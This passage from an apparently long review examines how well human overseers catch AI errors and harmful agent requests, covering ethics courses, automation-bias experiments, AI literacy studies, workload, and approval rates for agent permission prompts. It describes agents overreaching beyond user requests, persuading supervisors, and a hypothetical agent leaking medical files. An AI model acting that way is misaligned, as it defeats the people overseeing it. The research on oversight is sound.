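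*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports much larger gains from group discussions that included AI agents. Participants improved by 1.43 standard deviations in awareness of ethical issues in technology design and by 1.28 in reasoning about consequences, compared with an average gain in sensitivity of 0.42 from research ethics courses. But the larger figures compare the same people before and after, so part of the gain may come from having learned what the test measured. Some of it may also come from the discussion itself rather than the AI agents, since one participant said that "just having the chance to discuss ethics" had raised their awareness.

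Other evaluations are harder to interpret. In *The World of AI* (2025), first-year engineering students' average score for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. However, the first figure came from survey questions and the second from marks for a final presentation, so the difference is weak evidence of what students learned. *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025) used the same survey before and after an introductory course and found no significant improvement in awareness of AI ethics. The students had rated their awareness highly at the start, which left little room for improvement.

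Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, found a possible drawback of ethics instruction. They surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues and that workplaces would respond to concerns. But they also had more faith in technical solutions, agreeing more with statements like "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques."

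That belief could make a deployment approver too trusting. If the head of recruitment held it, she might approve the screening software because the vendor promised to correct the gap in rejection rates later. Greater confidence could be useful, since people who felt more able to act were more likely to say they had acted on an ethical problem at work. It could equally be the overconfidence that some researchers suspect made people score worse after ordinary research ethics courses.

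Courses were linked less strongly with faith in technology than with confidence (standardised coefficients of 0.17 and about 0.3, where 0 means no link). The survey cannot show that courses caused any of this. People keen on technology may be more likely to take such courses. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, and agreement raised the scores for both confidence and faith in technology.

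The table lists what each study recorded and, where possible, uses the four outcome levels introduced at the start. Opinions and attitudes fall below all four because a person can hold them without knowing or doing anything in particular.

| Study | Comparison | Level of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crafa and Scantamburlo | None | Opinions of the exercise, and unscored judgements on a described system |
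| McNamara and colleagues | Random assignment to see the code or not | Judgement on written cases |
| *Ethics Training Agents* | Same people before and after | Judgement on design decisions |
| *The World of AI* | Different measures before and after | Knowledge and judgement |
| *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* | Survey before and after | Attitudes and self-rated awareness |
| Padiyath and colleagues | People with and without a course, not assigned at random | Attitudes and confidence |
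| Abdalla and colleagues | None | Self-reported conduct |

None of these studies recorded what people did at work after a course. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which argues for adding ethics to courses on the theory of computing, the deepest claim of embedded ethics is that it produces graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build. The paper reports no known test of that claim for theory courses.

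### What computing students did when they looked for work

Abdalla and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all of whom had received some ethics teaching. They first asked respondents which companies they had applied to, and later asked about their concerns, such as whether their work might invade people's privacy. They then showed respondents any conflict between the two sets of answers and asked them to explain it.

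On average, respondents ranked ethical concerns below pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture and professional development. About 65 per cent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company involved in an activity they had expressed concern about, only 55 per cent said that learning of the company's involvement made them less likely to apply there.

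Many of the others did not deny the problem but said they needed the money, every large company did the same, somebody else would take the job, or managers and lawmakers were responsible. The insurer's supervisor could make similar excuses for batch 14, since the agent would send its request to another supervisor if he refused, and his manager had set the pace of the queue. A course might prepare him by having him answer these excuses in advance, as the more practical research ethics courses do when they cover the pressures people face.

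The survey shows that people can be taught ethics, express a concern and still act against it when a salary is at stake. It doesn't show that the teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, who might have cared even less. Applying to a large company is also not clearly wrong, and several respondents said it depended on the work they would do there.

Respondents also underestimated how much others cared. About 22 per cent were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1 per cent thought this was the typical view in their field. An overseer who wrongly believes colleagues don't care may keep quiet about a problem. An anonymous poll of the team could correct that belief in a few minutes, and might do more to encourage people to speak up than another lecture on privacy.

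### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and recorded choices that affected people's pay. The experiment shows how people decide when someone has already told them the morally important fact. It did not include ethics training, so it cannot show whether a course would work.

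The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to complete two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. In the other, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

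About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI system that took sex and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Neither had much influence. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But together these small shifts changed how participants treated men and women. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no such tendency, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system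 also led to worse treatment of Italian applicants.

Unlike the insurer's supervisor, these participants were told about the problem, but that was not enough. Ethics training might help in such cases, because the participants needed to give more weight to something they already knew.

Participants also had a financial reason not to overrule their AI system, since most would have earned the most by following it every time, whether it was the generic or the fair one. The generic system was also more accurate, at about 91 per cent against 85 for the fair one in the hiring task, so someone who overruled it for the sake of fairness could expect to lose a little money. If an employer judges recruiters on results that biased software improves, an ethics course would have to outweigh that incentive every day.

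The professionals' own values were part of the problem. Before choosing, they had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices as much with either AI system, including the fair one, as without AI. Training that mainly encourages people to trust their own moral sense would not help an overseer who sincerely prefers his compatriots. He would need to see how his preferences affect his decisions.

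Employers' expectations seemed to matter too. In interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

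The thirteen volunteers' answers fit what veterans said about the influence of their leaders, though such a small group is not strong evidence about a profession. If overseers follow company guidelines even against their own sense of fairness, a clear instruction from their employer to reject recommendations that depend on an applicant's sex may change more decisions than a seminar on equality. The experiment did not test such an instruction.

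Based on the experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends combining training with clear guidelines, continuous monitoring and changes to the AI systems. It also suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For the head of recruitment's team, this could be a monthly table of how often each recruiter overruled the software, broken down by the applicants' sex and nationality. The table would give recruiters information about their own decisions, which a general lesson about bias would not.

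### Reviewers' training and AI governance certificates

Some newer training gives people practice in reviewing AI projects. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe three-hour sessions they designed for policymakers, engineers, students and members of research ethics committees. Each session starts with half an hour of theory, followed by 90 minutes of group work on a realistic case and a general discussion.

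In the version for reviewers, groups use a checklist to find ethical issues in a proposed system and link each issue to a requirement, such as privacy or fairness. They then choose practical measures from a prepared list and look for conflicts between them. Keeping detailed logs, for example, makes a system's operators more accountable but can create a privacy risk. These steps address a common difficulty, since practitioners in an earlier survey had trouble turning ethical requirements into design measures.

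The sessions would help the head of recruitment decide what to demand from the vendor once she had found the gap in rejection rates. Participants in early pilots had trouble matching issues to the right requirement, but for her the matching matters less than finding the issue, because the applicants need her to hold the software back whether she classifies the gap under fairness or accountability.

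The usefulness of an AI governance certificate depends on what candidates have to do in its exam. Peris and Scantamburlo note in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* that AI ethics courses vary widely in content and approach. Certificates with similar names could likewise represent quite different knowledge, so an employer should read the syllabus and sample questions before requiring one.

Multiple-choice questions about laws and ethical principles would test only knowledge, and the ACM experiment is a reason not to assume that it changes decisions. A more useful exam would give candidates two vendors' reports, one with a serious fault in a table near the back and one that looks alarming but is sound. To pass, candidates would have to reject the first vendor's system and approve the second's.

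Even a good exam would need evidence that people who pass it decide better at work. Comparing certificate holders with their colleagues would not show this, because careful people may be more likely to seek a certificate. A better test would build on the study of the investment advisers' exam. The issuer of an AI governance certificate could randomly assign candidates to a syllabus with more ethics or one with more practice in finding AI errors. Employers could then compare how many harmful and harmless requests each group refused over the following year.

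## Training people to catch AI errors

If overseers miss an AI's error, they never consider the moral question it raises, so ethics training cannot help them with that question. An employer with one day for training might therefore teach staff to spot the AI's mistakes instead. Psychologists have tested this kind of training much more directly than they have tested ethics courses, though often on students and with small samples.

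Researchers call accepting wrong AI output over-reliance and rejecting sound output under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior, and that trust, a state of mind, only partly explains it.

Training people to check more of the evidence can reduce both kinds of error, though the checking takes some time. If training only makes them doubt the machine, they make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, like the supervisor in the earlier example who only became stricter.

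### Warning people about automation bias

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. The psychologist Linda Skitka ran experiments for NASA in which students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

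Students made a commission error when they followed a wrong instruction from the aid, and an omission error when they missed an event that the aid had not flagged.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a first experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. The aid failed to flag six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who watched the gauges themselves missed only 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

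A second experiment tested whether training would help. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, received one of three briefings. The first told them they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and the second told them they must. The third explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described both kinds of error and how to avoid them, and also told the students to check.

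| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias, and an instruction to check | 2.59 |

Only the third briefing produced a reliable improvement, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the first (an effect size of roughly 0.75). None of the briefings reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The published account, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same difference between the two types of error.

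This gives some support to the EU AI Act's clause on helping overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, since knowing about the bias helped more than an order to check. But that knowledge helped only when the aid had given students an instruction. "Translate documents, batch 14" is a similar case because the agent has sent the supervisor a request he can investigate. If the agent sends a file without asking, or a filter passes a harmful request as routine, nothing prompts him to look, and the experiment suggests that a warning about bias would not make him more likely to notice.

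Skitka reported only the two kinds of error, so we don't know whether the warned students also ignored more correct instructions. They had little reason to, because they could always find the right answer by glancing at the gauges or map. Overseers rarely have such clear evidence, and a warning could do more harm where checking is slow or inconclusive.

In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Ethics training that made overseers feel responsible for the outcome might therefore lead them to check more often. However, the students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have blamed the aid because they knew they had done badly.

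### Letting people see the machine fail

A trainer can also let people find out for themselves that a system makes mistakes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier studies by Manzey's research group, including Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Participants looked after a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair.

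In the version of this task that Manzey and colleagues describe, the readings that would confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to check most faults. The researchers could therefore see whether participants had looked at the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, much as the insurer could tell from its logs whether the supervisor had opened an attachment.

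When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants accepted it in the study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and 75 per cent did in the other study. Those who accepted it had generally been checking too little all along. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, checked less than those who had. People who had checked all the necessary readings seldom accepted a wrong diagnosis.

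Seeing a failure therefore helped people by making them check better, which should reduce commission errors. The studies provide little evidence about omission errors because they tested people with a false diagnosis rather than a missing alarm. Better checking is also more valuable than general doubt, because someone who opens three readings and finds that they support the aid will accept its diagnosis.

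Manzey and colleagues' experiments suggest that more checking will not prevent every error. Some people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not looked at everything. Others had seen the contradictory readings and discounted them, or had looked at them without taking them in. The insurer's supervisor could also open the attachment, glance at 300 medical files and approve the transfer out of habit. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of reliable performance did. A practice session with a few planted failures might therefore have a large effect for its length, although they did not test how long such an effect lasts in a job where the system rarely fails.

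### How far experience protects people

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether years of professional training help people catch AI errors. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

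| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the differences between the rows are encouraging, because they suggest that experience improved radiologists' ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If experience had only made them distrust AI, the most experienced should have done worse than the others when the suggestion was right, but they did slightly better.

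The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in hospitals, because its suggestions were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers. It also compared people who had chosen to stay in the profession for different lengths of time, so what they had learned may not explain the whole difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar result from a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. Those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was tiny and the cases were written descriptions instead of images.

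Professionals also make omission errors. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles what happened to Skitka's students when the aid gave no alert.

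Expertise may also fade once people work with AI every day. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If AI use caused it, employers could not rely on skills that overseers acquired before they started using AI.

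People sometimes agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors diagnosed simulated patients, sometimes with an AI's suggestions on screen and sometimes with the AI running out of sight. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis as the AI in 55.8 per cent of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 38.8 per cent if they could not. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). People and AIs often find the same cases hard, so training in scepticism will not prevent all shared errors. Preventing some of them requires better knowledge of the subject.

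### Physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

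Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would have been about twice the average loss across all cases.

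The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to flawed advice, but it does not show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how far untrained physicians' scores would have fallen. If they had dropped by 25 points, the training would have prevented almost half the damage, but if they had dropped by 14, it would have prevented none. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice.

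In a companion trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training worked through up to six cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. In the other trial, even the physicians who received planted errors in half their cases scored well above 42.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different participants, but a course that persuaded these physicians to ignore the model would probably have lowered their scores.

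This benefit cannot be credited to the training either. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine did not score measurably better with access to GPT-4 (76 per cent) than without it (74 per cent). Training might explain why the Pakistani physicians gained so much more, but so might their much lower starting score, which left more room for help, or other differences between the trials.

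A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that an accuracy cue and a coloured warning light beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points. Changing the screen therefore improved the physicians' performance beyond what their training course had achieved.

### A short text and a two-hour workshop

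Two studies of school students come closer to isolating the effect of AI literacy teaching, because each had an untrained comparison group. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. One group read only a general introduction. The other also read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading.

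The students then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were wrong. Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, against 55.9 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the students who had read the longer text also rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct answers, against 19.1 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

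The text therefore seems to have made students warier without making them better judges. They rejected about seven more wrong answers in every 100, and about 18 more right ones. Students who took longer to decide also rejected more answers, both wrong and right. The extra time did not help them much if they could not tell whether the mathematics was sound.

The sample was very small, and the researchers excluded five students who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed careless readers from only one of the groups, which made the randomly assigned groups less comparable. But the exclusion should have made the text look more effective than it was, so it does not explain the disappointing result. Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and another that reduced over-reliance by warning people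 that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. The second text told readers when to be suspicious, which is more useful than telling them only that AI makes mistakes.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer course that included practice. At a French middle school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they go wrong. Pupils then did exercises in small groups. They predicted whether a question to the AI would get a good answer, asked it, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary.

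Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of the suggestions left out important information, and nobody told the pupils this. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. They accepted good suggestions nearly as often as the others did (74.4 per cent compared with 79.2 per cent). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After accepting a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

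This looks like better discrimination, but the direct test was inconclusive. Clerc and colleagues calculated a discrimination index for each pupil. It averaged 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. That would help overseers too, since someone who finds a request odd may still approve it because they do not know what else to do.

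The workshop also seems to have made unnecessary refusals less harmful. Untrained pupils gave worse answers when they replaced a good suggestion with their own question, while trained pupils did so with no comparable decline. Likewise, a supervisor who wrongly refuses a translation request does little damage if he can immediately point the agent to the insurer's own tool.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. If they were less keen on school than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective.

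In both studies, students' self-reports were a poor guide to what they did. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not use it better. In the French school, pupils' views of their own knowledge of AI did not predict their choices or their marks. An employer that measures AI literacy by asking staff to rate their own may learn almost nothing about whether they catch errors.

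### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tutorial in which players take the role of a language model and go through the stages of its training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers according to what people would prefer. The examples include gender stereotypes and manipulative messages. The player's score goes up or down after each choice.

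Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Afterwards, the tutorial group rated their AI literacy at 55.22 on average, against 51.44 for the video group, an effect size of about 0.6. The questionnaire also covered AI ethics, but the researchers list improvements only in understanding, applying and programming AI and in data literacy. An employer that wants its overseers to understand ethics as well as AI should not assume that a technical course will teach both.

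Each participant next talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. People who had done the tutorial had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the agent wanted, though the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent.

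An overseer may need this kind of resistance, because an agent can argue for its own requests. The insurer's agent might add a note to batch 14 saying that 300 customers are waiting and that the website is widely used. But training should make the supervisor harder to persuade only when the argument is bad, and the evidence that it does this is mixed. The tutorial group complied less often in all three situations, including the request for charity. Among the people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the agent with no good reason ($43.18, against $60.82). Fan and colleagues see this as a sign that people distinguished between the requests, but the evidence is weak because the tutorial also affected who paid, so the averages compare different sorts of people.

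Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the video as after the tutorial, so lower trust does not explain the result. People who had done the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more ethical than other participants did, although it was steering them towards particular hotels.

### Tutors and lay participants

Knowledge of the subject can also make people overrule an AI when they shouldn't. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Everyone first studied guidelines on praising pupils effectively, such as mentioning a pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether examples of praise met the guidelines, in some rounds alone and in others with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time.

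When the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, tutors repeated its mistakes 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for lay participants. But tutors also overruled the AI more often when it was right (20.6 against 13.4 per cent). Their overall accuracy in these rounds was 70.3 per cent, against 74.2 per cent for lay participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all rounds, including those without AI, tutors' accuracy was 71.2 per cent and lay participants' was 74.7 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

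The table compares these results with those of the two school studies. It uses the same index of discrimination as the earlier examples, calculated from each group's average refusal rates, so its figures for the French pupils differ from the averages Clerc and colleagues published.

| Study | Group | Faulty suggestions refused | Sound suggestions refused | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
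| Puppart and Aru | General introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 |
| Puppart and Aru | Text on limits and use | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 |
| Clerc and colleagues | No workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 |
| Chen and colleagues | Lay participants | 24.5% | 13.4% | 0.42 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutors | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.41 |

All three trained or expert groups refused more faulty suggestions than their comparison groups. The tutors, however, were less willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was good or bad, and were no better than the public at telling the two apart.

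Whether that is a fault depends partly on how accurate the AI is. If both groups kept refusing at these rates, the tutors would have been more accurate than the lay participants only with an AI that was right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6 per cent of the examples correctly and the lay participants judged 71.4 per cent correctly, so the tutors' training had given them no advantage. Dratsch's experienced radiologists, by contrast, did much better than beginners when the AI was wrong, and no worse when it was right. Before appointing a senior lawyer or doctor to oversee an AI system, an employer should test whether that person can do the task well without it, because a senior person who can't may be more confident in disagreeing with the AI without being any better at catching its errors.

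### Choosing a course for the supervisor

Telling people only that AI can be wrong is the least promising kind of training, because they may reject good output along with bad. The better results came from teaching people about a particular kind of error or giving them practice at checking. But the practical courses were also longer than Puppart and Aru's text, and the studies used different tasks, so practice may not explain the better results.

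The insurer's supervisor could spend an hour practicing on 60 old requests, including harmful ones with innocent labels and harmless ones with alarming labels. After each decision, he would learn immediately whether he was right and which file contained the evidence. The session would also need to include actions that the agent took without asking, which he could find only by reading its activity log. Skitka's results suggest that a warning about automation bias will not get him into the habit of reading the log.

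Such a course could plausibly prevent more leaks than an ethics course. If it cut the supervisor's wrongful approvals by a third, as the best briefing did for Skitka's students, he would stop about 24 of the 50 harmful requests in the earlier example instead of 12. If an ethics course improved his decisions as much as such courses improve scores on tests of judgement, he would stop only one or two more than 12. But this comparison is biased towards the error course, because Skitka's students could see the correct information on the same screen and started work soon after the briefing. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some overseers study ethics, others practise finding errors, and researchers count each group's wrongful approvals.

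The effects may also be short-lived. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and participants in the Skitka, Fan, and Puppart and Aru studies took theirs in the same session as the training. An agent supervisor may go for weeks without meeting a harmful request, and the longer he goes without one, the more reason he has to stop opening attachments. The insurer could add a few fake harmful requests to his queue every month, with the transfer disabled, and tell him afterwards which ones he missed. This would keep him in practice and help the insurer estimate how many real ones he was missing.

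## How working conditions shape overseers' decisions

Practice at finding errors may teach the insurer's supervisor to recognize a harmful request, but he then goes back to a queue of forty requests an hour and a manager who counts how many he clears. Whether he uses what he learned depends on how long he can spend on each request, whether he is allowed to refuse it, what consequences he faces for refusing, and who takes the blame if he is wrong.

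### Time, authority and targets

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes mistaken assumptions about human oversight, such as the belief that overseers always have the authority and the means to overrule a system. In several of its examples, people were formally in charge but made little difference.

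Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could overrule the program, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

In Australia, the Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and demanded repayment when the two did not match. Employees were supposed to review the demands, but many passed them on without a proper check. Their targets were based on the number of debt notices they issued, not the accuracy of the notices. According to the EDPS, these employees could in theory overrule the system and understood it well enough to do so.

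People who advise on a system before its release can lack authority too. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Some of the Polish advisers could have applied ethics training only by doing what their managers had forbidden, and the Australian employees only by missing their targets. A few might have done so, but an employer can't rely on staff disobedience as a safeguard. The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such problems are. They also don't isolate one cause, since the Polish advisers were short of training as well as time.

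Time limits force overseers to choose what to examine. If reading an attachment properly takes five minutes, the insurer's supervisor can read four an hour if he spends no more than 67 seconds on each of the other 36 requests. He has to pick those four mostly by their labels, so he may skip "translate documents, batch 14" because its label is dull. Training could help him choose better. The insurer could also approve its own translation tool in advance, so that harmless requests to use it never reach him.

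### How often people approve agents' requests

Most figures on approvals come from software developers, who were among the first to use AI agents heavily. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. The EDPS describes a similar finding from an outside audit in Spain, where police officers followed a system's domestic violence risk ratings in 95 per cent of cases.

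A careful supervisor can have a high approval rate, because the right rate depends on how many requests are harmful. In the earlier example, the insurer's supervisor refuses 12 harmful requests and 19 harmless ones out of 1,000, so he approves 96.9 per cent. A perfect supervisor would refuse all 50 harmful requests and approve 95 per cent. Someone who refused 31 requests at random would have the same approval rate as the insurer's supervisor but would stop only one or two harmful requests. If just one request in 1,000 were harmful, a 97 per cent approval rate would mean at least 29 needless refusals.

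Anthropic contrasts the 97 per cent with the 39 per cent of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. This may mean that users examine plans more closely, but we would expect more rejections anyway, because a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wanted.

Planting a harmful request is a better test, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests. The insurer's supervisor reaches 50 requests after an hour and a quarter.

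The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the failure rate on an obvious danger was 86 per cent, so real users could do much better than the testers and still miss a great deal.

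Experience changes how people supervise agents, and not only by making them less attentive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to their watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than checking each step in advance.

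That can be a sensible way to supervise programming, where people can undo most mistakes. It would not help with batch 14, because nobody can recall medical files once a stranger has them. The interruptions are also weak evidence that people were watching for harm. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

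Developers' accounts suggest that some of the change is fatigue. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent approved by default, and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. But 77 per cent said they took more care over requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so many were still checking but gave more attention to some requests than others. People tend to overstate their diligence, so they were probably somewhat less careful than they reported.

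Asking people to set rules in advance, before they are tired, does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated agent that took actions beyond what its user had requested. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants who supervised a simulated day of work, those who wrote their own rules blocked less of this overreach than those who approved each action separately. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

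### What the screen shows

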